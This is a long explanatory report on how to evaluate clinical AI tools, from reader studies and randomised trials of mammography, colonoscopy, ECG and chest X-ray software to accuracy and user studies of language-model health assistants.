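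|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, so the Norwegian data fit poorly with a lasting loss of that size, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

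The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is gone, but a hospital where the tool is available only on some days or in some rooms might still see it. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It left out polyps under 5 mm, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and trainees normally improve over two years, which could mask a loss.

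### What to require

A buyer should first check that the readers in a study resemble the hospital's own staff. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 British study, recruited 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers. They had 3 to 36 years of experience, and only one had used AI before. The study trained them as a clinic might, with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI's decision beside the correct answer. If radiographers will read the hospital's chest X-rays, a study of only chest specialists is weak support for the tool.

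The test cases should include many that the tool gets wrong. A random set of 300 X-rays at 2% prevalence would contain about six cancers, and the tool would probably miss one at most. Researchers therefore have to add more cancers and more cases the tool gets wrong. They also have to report readers' accuracy separately for cancers the tool flagged, cancers it missed, false alarms and X-rays it correctly cleared. The hospital can then weight each result by how often that situation arises among its own patients. A reader study alone can't show how radiologists behave when cancer is rare, so the hospital also needs a live study at its normal prevalence.

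The live study should report reading time with and without the tool, flags per radiologist per day, the share of flags that radiologists overrule, and the number of images the software rejects. Checking false alarms can use up the time saved on clear X-rays, so total reading time for the list matters more than the time per image.

Hospitals should also test unaided skill before introducing the tool and once a year afterwards. The Polish team could use routine colonoscopies for this because more than a fifth of them found an adenoma. Lung cancer is much rarer, and 1,443 X-rays at 2% prevalence would contain only about 29 cases. A hospital would do better to have its radiologists read a fixed number of old X-rays without the tool, using a fresh set each year with enough cancers to detect a real decline in skill.

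## Finding out whether patients do better

Suppose the chest X-ray tool has done well in every test so far. With its help, the hospital's radiologists find 180 of the 200 lung cancers among 10,000 patients, 20 more than they find alone. Those 20 patients benefit only if the earlier diagnosis gets them treated sooner and the treatment works better as a result.

### From a test result to a longer life

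*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes a test as the first step in a process. A clinician considers the result alongside other evidence, reaches a diagnosis and chooses a treatment, which the patient then receives. The paper reviews trials that randomly assigned patients to different tests, and gives examples of a better test failing to help because of a later step. In one trial, PET scans identified people with lung cancer whose disease had spread too far for surgery to cure, but surgeons still preferred to confirm the spread in the usual way, so just as many patients had their chests opened. In another, a genetic test for the cause of chest infections did not speed up treatment because doctors waited for the slower bacterial results.

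Tests can also change how patients feel, whatever their doctors do. People with back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and worse health than people who only saw a doctor, perhaps because the image showed harmless abnormalities that seemed to explain their pain. But faster results sometimes help. In patients who had caught pneumonia on a ventilator, a rapid test for antibiotic resistance gave results 2.8 days sooner on average, and these patients had fewer days of fever and came off the ventilator earlier.

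For the X-ray tool, some of the 20 extra cancers would soon have come to light anyway, because the patient kept coughing and the general practitioner ordered another test. Others will have spread too far for an earlier start to make a difference. Suppose the numbers are these:

| Step | Assumption | Patients per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist finds a cancer only because of the tool | | 20 |
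| Nobody would have found it soon afterwards | Half of the 20 | 10 |
| The patient can have treatment earlier | 60% of the 10 | 6 |
| The earlier treatment prevents a death | One in five of the 6 | 1.2 |

The sensitivity of the radiologists rises from 80% to 90%, and about one patient in 10,000 avoids dying of lung cancer.

The hospital has to weigh the life saved against the extra scans. If the tool's false alarms lead to 300 more CT scans of people without cancer, there are 250 unnecessary scans for each death averted. Most of these people will worry a little and receive a small dose of radiation, but a few will have a biopsy, which can collapse a lung.

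The net benefit calculation implies that, for a patient who would want a scan at a 3% risk of cancer, 300 unnecessary scans cancel out the benefit of finding about 9 cancers, so finding 20 more cancers seems to justify the scans easily. But if only the six patients who start treatment earlier benefit, the scans do more harm than good.

A trial that measured deaths directly would have to be enormous. Suppose that 120 of the 200 patients with cancer die of it when radiologists read alone, which is 1.2% of everyone who has an X-ray. With the tool, the rate falls to 1.188%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

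n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each arm. Here that is about 13 million, or 26 million altogether, more than a third of the population of the United Kingdom. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn that trials of tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments. In a drug trial everybody in one arm takes the drug, but the X-ray tool brings treatment forward for only six patients in 10,000.

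### When accuracy is enough

The table above is an example of linked evidence, in which researchers combine the accuracy of a test from one set of studies with the effect of treatment from another to estimate what happens to patients. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* describes assessments that used two separate reviews for this purpose, one of the test and one of the treatment changes that follow from it.

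The estimate is no more reliable than its weakest assumption. If 25% to 75% of the extra cancers would soon have come to light anyway, 40% to 80% of the rest are treatable earlier, and treatment saves 10% to 30% of those patients, then the tool averts 0.2 to 3.6 deaths per 10,000 patients. A hospital might accept 300 extra scans to avert 3.6 deaths but not to avert 0.2. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of assessment agencies' guidance, reports that methods for linking evidence still need development, particularly for handling studies that differ from one another.

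Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes explained in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2006 when accuracy studies can replace a trial. The easiest case is a new test that finds the same patients as the old one but is safer or cheaper. If trials have already shown that treating those patients works, another trial is unnecessary. The same is usually true of a test that finds the same patients with fewer false alarms, because the people it correctly clears avoid unnecessary tests or treatment.

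A more sensitive test is harder to judge because the extra patients it detects may differ from those in the treatment trials. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) set two conditions for applying the trial results to these patients. Their risk without treatment must be high enough to justify treating them, and treatment must reduce that risk by about the same proportion as in the trials. For example, MRI finds areas of breast cancer that other imaging misses, and women with these findings often have more extensive surgery. Whether the surgery helps them depends on whether they really are more likely to have a recurrence. When that is in doubt, the researchers recommend randomised trials.

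Pulmonary embolism shows the risk of relying on the old trials. In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues use it to show how a more sensitive test, CT angiography, finds milder disease than the older lung scan. In 2011, Renda Wiener and colleagues reported that the rate of diagnosed embolism in the United States rose by 81% in the eight years after CT angiography came into use, while the death rate from embolism hardly changed. Complications probably caused by blood-thinning drugs also rose. Many of the extra clots were real, so an accuracy study would have counted finding them as a success, even though the patients may have been better off without the diagnosis.

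A trial is also needed if the tool changes care in a way nobody has studied. If the X-ray tool replaced one of two readers, a good study showing that it was just as accurate might be enough. But if its flags sent patients to a CT scan without a radiologist's opinion, the hospital would have no evidence about how those patients fare.

### Changes in treatment as a substitute for outcomes

Many studies measure whether a test changes what doctors do, but not whether patients do better. Staub and colleagues describe three designs. The best is a randomised trial that compares what doctors actually do after each test. Another extends an accuracy study by recording which treatment patients received after a positive or negative result. In the most common, doctors state their plan before they see the result and again afterwards. They may be less careful with the first plan because they know they can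 revise it, which would make the test appear to change more decisions than it does.

A study of the X-ray tool could report that radiologists recommended 320 more CT scans per 10,000 patients when they used it. That figure would be the same whether the scans found 20 cancers or two, so it means little without evidence on accuracy and on the benefit of treatment. A tool may also affect what doctors think without affecting the care they give. In a trial of imaging for low back pain, scans made doctors more confident in their diagnoses but did not alter their treatment plans.

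Even a change in treatment predicts little about patients' health. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which covers trials of diagnostic rules, cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of tests. In that analysis, the tests' effects on later investigations and treatments did not correlate with their effects on patients. Few of the trials in the review itself reported any patient outcome.

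### Two generations of software for mammograms

In 1998 the FDA approved the first software for reading mammograms in the United States, based on promising accuracy on selected test sets. The software, called computer-aided detection, marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. After seven American facilities introduced it by 2002, their biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The number of cancers they found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

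That was early in the software's history, and only 156 of the women screened after its introduction turned out to have cancer. A much larger study reached a similar conclusion. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it.

| | With the software | Without it |
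|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The only gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. Because women were not randomly assigned, a hidden difference between the two groups could have masked a small benefit.

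By 2008, radiologists were using the software on 74% of the screening mammograms paid for by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Lehman and colleagues estimate its cost at more than $400 million a year. They calculate that, at best, the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and that radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

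The same kind of software looked better in a British trial that made a different comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers, the usual practice in British screening. Of 227 cancers in women whose mammograms were read both ways, two readers found 199 and one reader with the software found 198. The software could therefore save a second reader's time in Britain, but it gave no measurable help to American radiologists, who mostly read alone.

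MASAI tested modern AI in a role like the British one, in 105,934 Swedish women. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the outcomes over the next two years. The screening counts below are calculated from the sensitivities in that paper.

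| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not make interval cancers much more common, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data therefore fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which is within the 20% limit, so the trial met its aim. Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would take a trial with about 590,000 women in each arm.

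The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret because doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Some of these are cancers that standard screening would have found a round or two later, and others may be overdiagnosed. Both kinds raise sensitivity even if interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78%. Comparing the number of cancers found in each group at later screening rounds would help to separate the two, because early detection should lower the AI group's later count and overdiagnosis should not.

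Other results favour the AI group, which had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). The researchers present these differences descriptively, and the numbers are small. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A screening service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for that reason, since the trial gives good evidence that it does not lead to many more interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

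### Colonoscopy and the disagreement over small polyps

Researchers have run more randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy than in almost any other field of medicine. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) summarises 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. They found advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without. With AI, doctors found an average of 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy but only 0.01 more advanced adenomas, so only about one in 20 of the extra adenomas was advanced.

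AI also led doctors to find, in more patients, polyps that cannot become cancer (34.0% of patients, compared with 28.8% without AI). *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes an analysis of 28 trials in which doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless.

None of the 44 trials measured whether fewer people got bowel cancer. A team therefore built a computer model that simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years.

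| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

The extra follow-up is nearly certain, but the benefit is small and may not exist. If the central estimates are right, 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented.

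The link between finding adenomas and preventing cancer is the weakest part of the model. It comes from an observational study in which patients of doctors who found more adenomas had fewer cancers later. Those doctors may also be more thorough in other ways, such as cleaning the bowel wall to look behind its folds or removing polyps completely. The extra adenomas found with AI are mostly tiny, and the study doesn't establish that removing them prevents cancer to the same degree. Adenoma detection is a surrogate outcome, meaning it stands in for what matters to patients, and a gain in detection from software may prevent fewer cancers than the same gain from a careful doctor.

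In March 2025, three organisations published guidelines based on this evidence. The European society voted 13 to 6 to recommend AI, while the *BMJ*'s panel recommended against using it routinely. Both recommendations were weak, meaning the choice was close or uncertain. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. Its *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* accepts adenoma detection as an important surrogate but rates the certainty of the evidence on cancer and deaths as very low.

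*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025) attributes the split to how the panels weighed the uncertainty and to who sat on them. The European panel consisted only of clinicians, the *BMJ* panel included patients and methodologists, and the American panel included methodologists but no patients. Endoscopists may see a missed adenoma as a personal failure, while patients undergo the extra colonoscopies. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* makes AI the preferred choice where it is available and calls for studies of advanced adenomas and cancer.

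The results may also depend on the product. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes two analyses of 48 trials each. In one, two products found more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss. In the other, no product significantly improved detection of these lesions or advanced adenomas. In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) pooled the studies of each product separately, which is more useful to a hospital than an average that includes products it will not use.

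A trial could settle whether patients do better. To detect a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000, it would need about 98,000 people in each arm, followed for ten years. That would be expensive, but the trial would enroll less than twice as many people as MASAI did.

### Heart tracings and chest X-rays

Some of the most informative trials have tested AI that reads ECGs. In the EAGLE trial, which Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published in 2021, software looked for signs of a weakly pumping heart in the ECGs of 22,641 adults in primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams to see the AI result or not. Within 90 days, doctors had diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the result and 1.6% of the others.

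Even when doctors saw the AI's flag, only about half of the flagged patients had the heart ultrasound that would confirm the diagnosis, and better software would not have fixed that. Effective drugs exist for a weakly pumping heart, so the extra diagnoses probably helped some people, but the trial did not measure how many.

Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) measured deaths in a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Their software estimated a patient's risk of death from the ECG and alerted the doctor when it was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, a relative reduction of 17% (confidence interval 1% to 30%). Nearly all of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care when their doctors had the alert. This is consistent with the alerts reducing deaths by changing treatment.

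The same trial reported that deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. Almost no treatment in cardiology has an effect that large, so readers should be wary. Doctors knew who was getting alerts, which could have affected the care they gave, and the effect may be smaller at a hospital that already monitors such patients closely. The trial is still far stronger evidence than an AUC. About 16,000 patients were enough to measure deaths because death was common in this group and doctors could act within hours, neither of which is true for the X-ray tool.

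Trials of chest X-ray software mostly measure what radiologists find. Ju Gang Nam and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 10,476 people at a Korean health check-up centre to have their X-rays read with or without AI. Radiologists found lung nodules that needed further action in 0.59% of the group read with AI and 0.25% of the group read without it. Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues (2023) found that AI did not improve the sensitivity of readings in a trial of 3,576 emergency patients with breathing problems or similar symptoms. Emergency patients often have pneumonia or fluid on the lungs, which doctors already expect, but a small nodule in a healthy-looking person is easy to overlook.

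LungIMPACT compared ways of ordering the radiologists' queue. Both arms had AI, so it could not measure what AI adds to the reading. Reordering the queue alone can speed up diagnosis by no more than the time an X-ray would have waited to be read. If a report takes three days and a CT scan takes four weeks, reading the X-ray at once saves three days, unless the hospital also keeps scanner slots free for these patients. Hospitals should therefore measure the time from X-ray to CT scan and to the start of treatment, as well as to the radiologist's report.

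### Making a trial small enough to run

Researchers can shrink a trial by choosing an earlier outcome or by leaving out patients for whom the tool makes no difference. For the X-ray tool, one earlier outcome is the number of patients whose cancer is advanced when doctors diagnose it. Suppose there are 120 such patients per 10,000 without the tool and 114 with it.

Another option is to give everyone both tests, then randomise and follow only the patients whose results disagree. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011) explain how to plan such a trial in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*. Here, the radiologist would read each X-ray alone and then with the tool. The 320 patients per 10,000 for whom she recommends a scan only after using the tool would be randomised to have one or continue with their usual care.

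| Trial | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients randomised per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from lung cancer, everyone | 1.2% | 1.188% | 13 million |
| Cancer advanced at diagnosis, everyone | 1.2% | 1.14% | 504,000 |
| Deaths from lung cancer, discordant patients only | 3.75% | 3.375% | 38,000 |

The last trial still needs about 2.4 million X-rays to find enough patients whose tests disagree. It also means leaving people unscanned after a radiologist suspects cancer, which an ethics committee might well refuse. The design suits cases where doctors do not know whether acting on the extra findings helps, such as tiny clots in the lung. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes how to adjust the size of such a trial while it is running, since nobody knows at the start how often the tests will disagree.

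The number of late-stage diagnoses is a better surrogate than the number of cancers found, because finding overdiagnosed cancers doesn't reduce it. It is still a surrogate, since if doctors find a cancer earlier, the patient may know about it for longer but die at the same time as they would have anyway.

The researchers also have to decide what to randomise:

| Design | How it works | When it suits | Main weakness |
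|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Chance decides for each patient whether the clinician uses the tool | The software can switch itself on or off for each image, as in MASAI | Clinicians may carry over what they learn from the tool to patients in the control group |
| Cluster | Chance decides for each practice, ward or team | The tool changes how a whole team works, as in EAGLE | It needs more patients, and a few unusual practices can tilt the result |
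| Stepped-wedge | Every site starts without the tool and switches to it in a random order | The hospital group will introduce the tool everywhere anyway | Care may change over time for other reasons |

Cluster trials need more patients because patients at the same practice resemble one another, so each additional patient adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per practice and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between practices. With 500 patients X-rayed per practice and an ICC of 0.001, the factor is 1.5, so the late-stage trial would need 756,000 patients per arm. With an ICC of 0.01, the factor is 6.

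In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the X-rays read with the tool come from the later months. If a new CT scanner opens halfway through, patients will get diagnoses sooner whether or not the tool helps. Statisticians can adjust for the calendar month while some sites are still working without the tool, but not after the last site has switched. A new scanner at only a few sites is harder to adjust for. Still, a hospital group already planning to introduce the tool in stages will get much better evidence by drawing lots for the order than by comparing each hospital before and after. The Polish colonoscopy study would have been more convincing if the order had been drawn by lot.

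### What the trials report

In 2020, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for AI to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, how they obtained and selected the input data, how they handled poor or missing inputs, and what training users needed. They should also explain how the output fed into clinical decisions, analyse the software's errors and say whether others can access it.

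These details let a buyer judge whether a result applies to its own hospital. If a trial of the X-ray tool found no benefit, the buyer would want to know whether the software missed the cancers, radiologists ignored its flags or patients waited too long for scans. Only the first problem calls for better software. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues recommend recording each step for the same reason. In the PET trial, those records showed that surgeons had stuck to their usual practice, so the failure did not come from the scan.

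Early trials of AI fell well short of this standard. Deborah Plana and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 trials of machine learning in health care and found that none met every CONSORT-AI item. In 38 of them, the researchers did not analyse the software's errors. About half of the 41 trials took place at a single site.

In 2024, Ryan Han and colleagues published a larger review of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice. The main result favoured the AI in 70 of them (81%). This is less impressive than it seems because the outcomes were mostly how much clinicians found or how accurate they were, and software that marks polyps will very likely lead doctors to find more polyps. Trials with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished, and Bretthauer and colleagues list publication bias as a reason to doubt the colonoscopy figures. Most of the 86 trials took place at one centre, and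 more were in gastroenterology than in any other specialty.

### Software that changes before the trial ends

Developers object that a trial takes years, while their software changes every few months. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its final results came out in January 2026. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* acknowledges that a technology has often changed by the time a trial of it ends, so a hospital that insists on a trial of the current version will never have one.

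An update usually changes only what the software flags, not how quickly patients get a CT scan or whether early surgery saves lives. Researchers can therefore store every image from a trial with the patient's outcome, and run each new version on the archive. If the new version flags nearly the same cancers with no more false alarms, the trial's result probably still holds. If it flags many more small cancers, the trial doesn't show whether finding them helps, and the developer should run a new study of patients with these cancers. Stored images also can't show whether clinicians respond differently to a new version, so a short live study is worth doing after any change to how the software displays its results.

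Trials can be faster than MASAI. EAGLE and the Taiwanese ECG trial both measured their main outcomes within 90 days, and hospital records and cancer registries can supply many outcomes without extra patient visits. A trial can also allow software updates under a rule fixed in advance, so that it tests the policy of using the software and keeping it up to date. The researchers then need to record which version processed each patient's image, in line with CONSORT-AI.

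Waiting for evidence can harm patients. If the X-ray tool averts 1.2 deaths per 10,000 patients, a hospital that takes 10,000 of these X-rays a year will have about one avoidable death for each year it delays. If the tool averts no deaths, waiting spares 300 people a needless scan each year. A stepped-wedge trial reduces the harm from delay, because some hospitals start using the tool straight away and all of them have it by the end.

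## Evaluating tools built on language models

The chest X-ray tool answers one question about one disease, whereas an assistant built on a large language model will respond to almost anything a patient or doctor types. A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text how to write a fitting reply. Suppose a patient tells the assistant on her general practice's website that she has been coughing for six weeks and feels tired. The assistant asks some questions, lists possible causes and advises her how soon to see a doctor. That conversation does not fit into a two-by-two table, and most other parts of an accuracy study need changing too.

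### Adapting the accuracy study

Patients who write to the practice could have any of thousands of conditions, so no study can measure the assistant's sensitivity for each one. As with the X-ray tool, the overall share of correct answers hides failures on the rare, dangerous ones. A list of ten possible causes will include the right one more often than a list of three, so researchers should fix the length of the assistant's list. They should also decide in advance which dangerous conditions it must not miss, and include enough patients with those conditions to measure its sensitivity for them. Patients act on the assistant's advice about how soon to seek care, so researchers should score that too.

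Cases that doctors write for a study are much tidier than messages from real patients, who describe the same illness in different words, leave out symptoms and make spelling mistakes. The model's training text may also include published examination questions and case reports, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Evaluators can address both problems by testing the assistant on unedited, unpublished messages from real patients, preferably written after the model's training data ends.

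The same message can also produce different answers, because the program usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose two assistants each recognise 90 of 100 emergencies when tested once. When researchers run every case ten times, Assistant A recognises the same 90 each time, but Assistant B has a 90% chance of recognising any emergency on each run, so it recognises only about 35 of the 100 on all ten runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The developer can look for what A's ten missed cases have in common, but B could miss any emergency. A study should run each case several times and report how many cases ever received a dangerous answer, as well as the average. As with repeated readings in a reader study, the extra runs don't count as extra patients.

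Many companies build their assistants on another company's model, which its owner may update without notice. A manufacturer can fix the version by contract, and researchers should report which version they tested. The hospital should keep a private set of cases and regularly retest the assistant on them to check for unannounced changes. Outsiders testing a consumer chatbot can't fix the version and can only record the date of each test.

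The people who grade the free-text answers should not know whether an answer came from the assistant or a doctor, and at least two should grade the same answers so that the study can report how often they agree. They should grade errors by how much harm they could cause, since advising an unnecessary appointment is much less dangerous than telling someone with a bleed in the brain to lie down.

Developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a method in which engineers and radiologists audit the grading model and expect to accept more than 95% of its verdicts. That standard may be too low when dangerous answers are rare. If 1% of answers are dangerous, and the grader correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous answers and 95% of the acceptable ones, it will mark 5.9% of all answers as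 dangerous. Most of those will be false alarms, as they were for the expert panel in the X-ray example. Doctors would need to check every answer marked as dangerous and a random sample of the others.

### Examinations and written cases

Examination scores are the weakest evidence. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing examinations, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores poorly predicted how well people did when using the same models. The researchers selected 236 examination questions on the conditions in their ten test cases. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right.

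Written cases are closer to practice, and recent models still make dangerous errors on them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 benchmark of questions about breathing problems, counted how often each model advised less urgent care than a high-risk case needed. ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even if those 50 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5's 8% would run from about 2% to 19%. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the rate of insufficiently urgent advice across all cases was 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Doubao, a Chinese model. In cases that needed a full crisis response, ChatGPT gave one in only 12 of 30 responses, and the other models did worse.

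The mix of cases affects these scores as much as it affects the accuracy of an X-ray tool. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance, including how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 30 scenarios, each written with and without findings such as blood results. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 16 versions of each, which gave 960 responses. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency. Half of the cases had a single correct answer:

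| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% |

The last figure is the most alarming, because the chatbot told the other 52% of emergency patients that they could wait a day or two. But the 64 responses covered only two illnesses. The chatbot gave the wrong advice in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One response about asthma described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then discounted it. The blood results in the ketoacidosis case were borderline by the usual definition, so some doctors might have hesitated too.

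In a supplementary test, the chatbot recognised the emergency in all 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including these responses would cut the failure rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage estimates how often real emergency patients get bad advice, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to the chatbot. The asthma result is still serious, since asthma attacks are common and the chatbot failed in nearly every version.

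The researchers also made the chatbot choose one of four levels, whereas a normal reply might have added that the patient should go to hospital if her breathing got worse. They argue that real users would get worse results than the tidy test cases because people leave out symptoms. That is plausible, although a real user can also answer a follow-up question.

Researchers should vary irrelevant details when testing these tools, because such details can change the response. In one test, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal blood results.

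### When members of the public use the tool

Tests of an AI assistant need real users, because its answers depend on what users type and its effect depends on what they do with the replies. Bean's team randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

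When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. They did so in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, depending on the model, and fewer than 35% of those participants then named a relevant condition themselves. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with participants who used a model. Participants who used a model chose the right action no more often than the control group, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

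The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

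Developers often test assistants by having a second language model play the patient. When Bean's team tried this, the simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the simulated results only weakly predicted which cases people would find hard. A simulated patient probably describes its symptoms more completely than an anxious person does.

The trial has two weaknesses. Participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really ill know more about their symptoms than a short text contains. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A practice buying an assistant in late 2026 can't assume the gap between the model and its users has closed or remains as wide, so the manufacturer should run the same kind of trial on the current version.

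Real patients may also ignore correct advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of AI triage tools in general, describes a study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The reviewers found no reports of serious harm attributed to the tools. But the studies that reported how often tools underestimated urgency each covered between 126 and 877 assessments, too few to rule out rare harms.

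### Doctors and their patients

The first well-known trial of doctors using a language model found little benefit, even though doctors should be better than laypeople at judging a model's suggestions. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 American doctors, half using GPT-4 and half using their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

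A second trial by Goh's team, published in 2025, tested decisions about treatment and further care. The 92 participating doctors scored about 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. The two trials' results may differ because they tested different tasks. Both trials used written cases and a model that is now several generations old, so neither result is a good estimate of how much a current assistant would help in a clinic.

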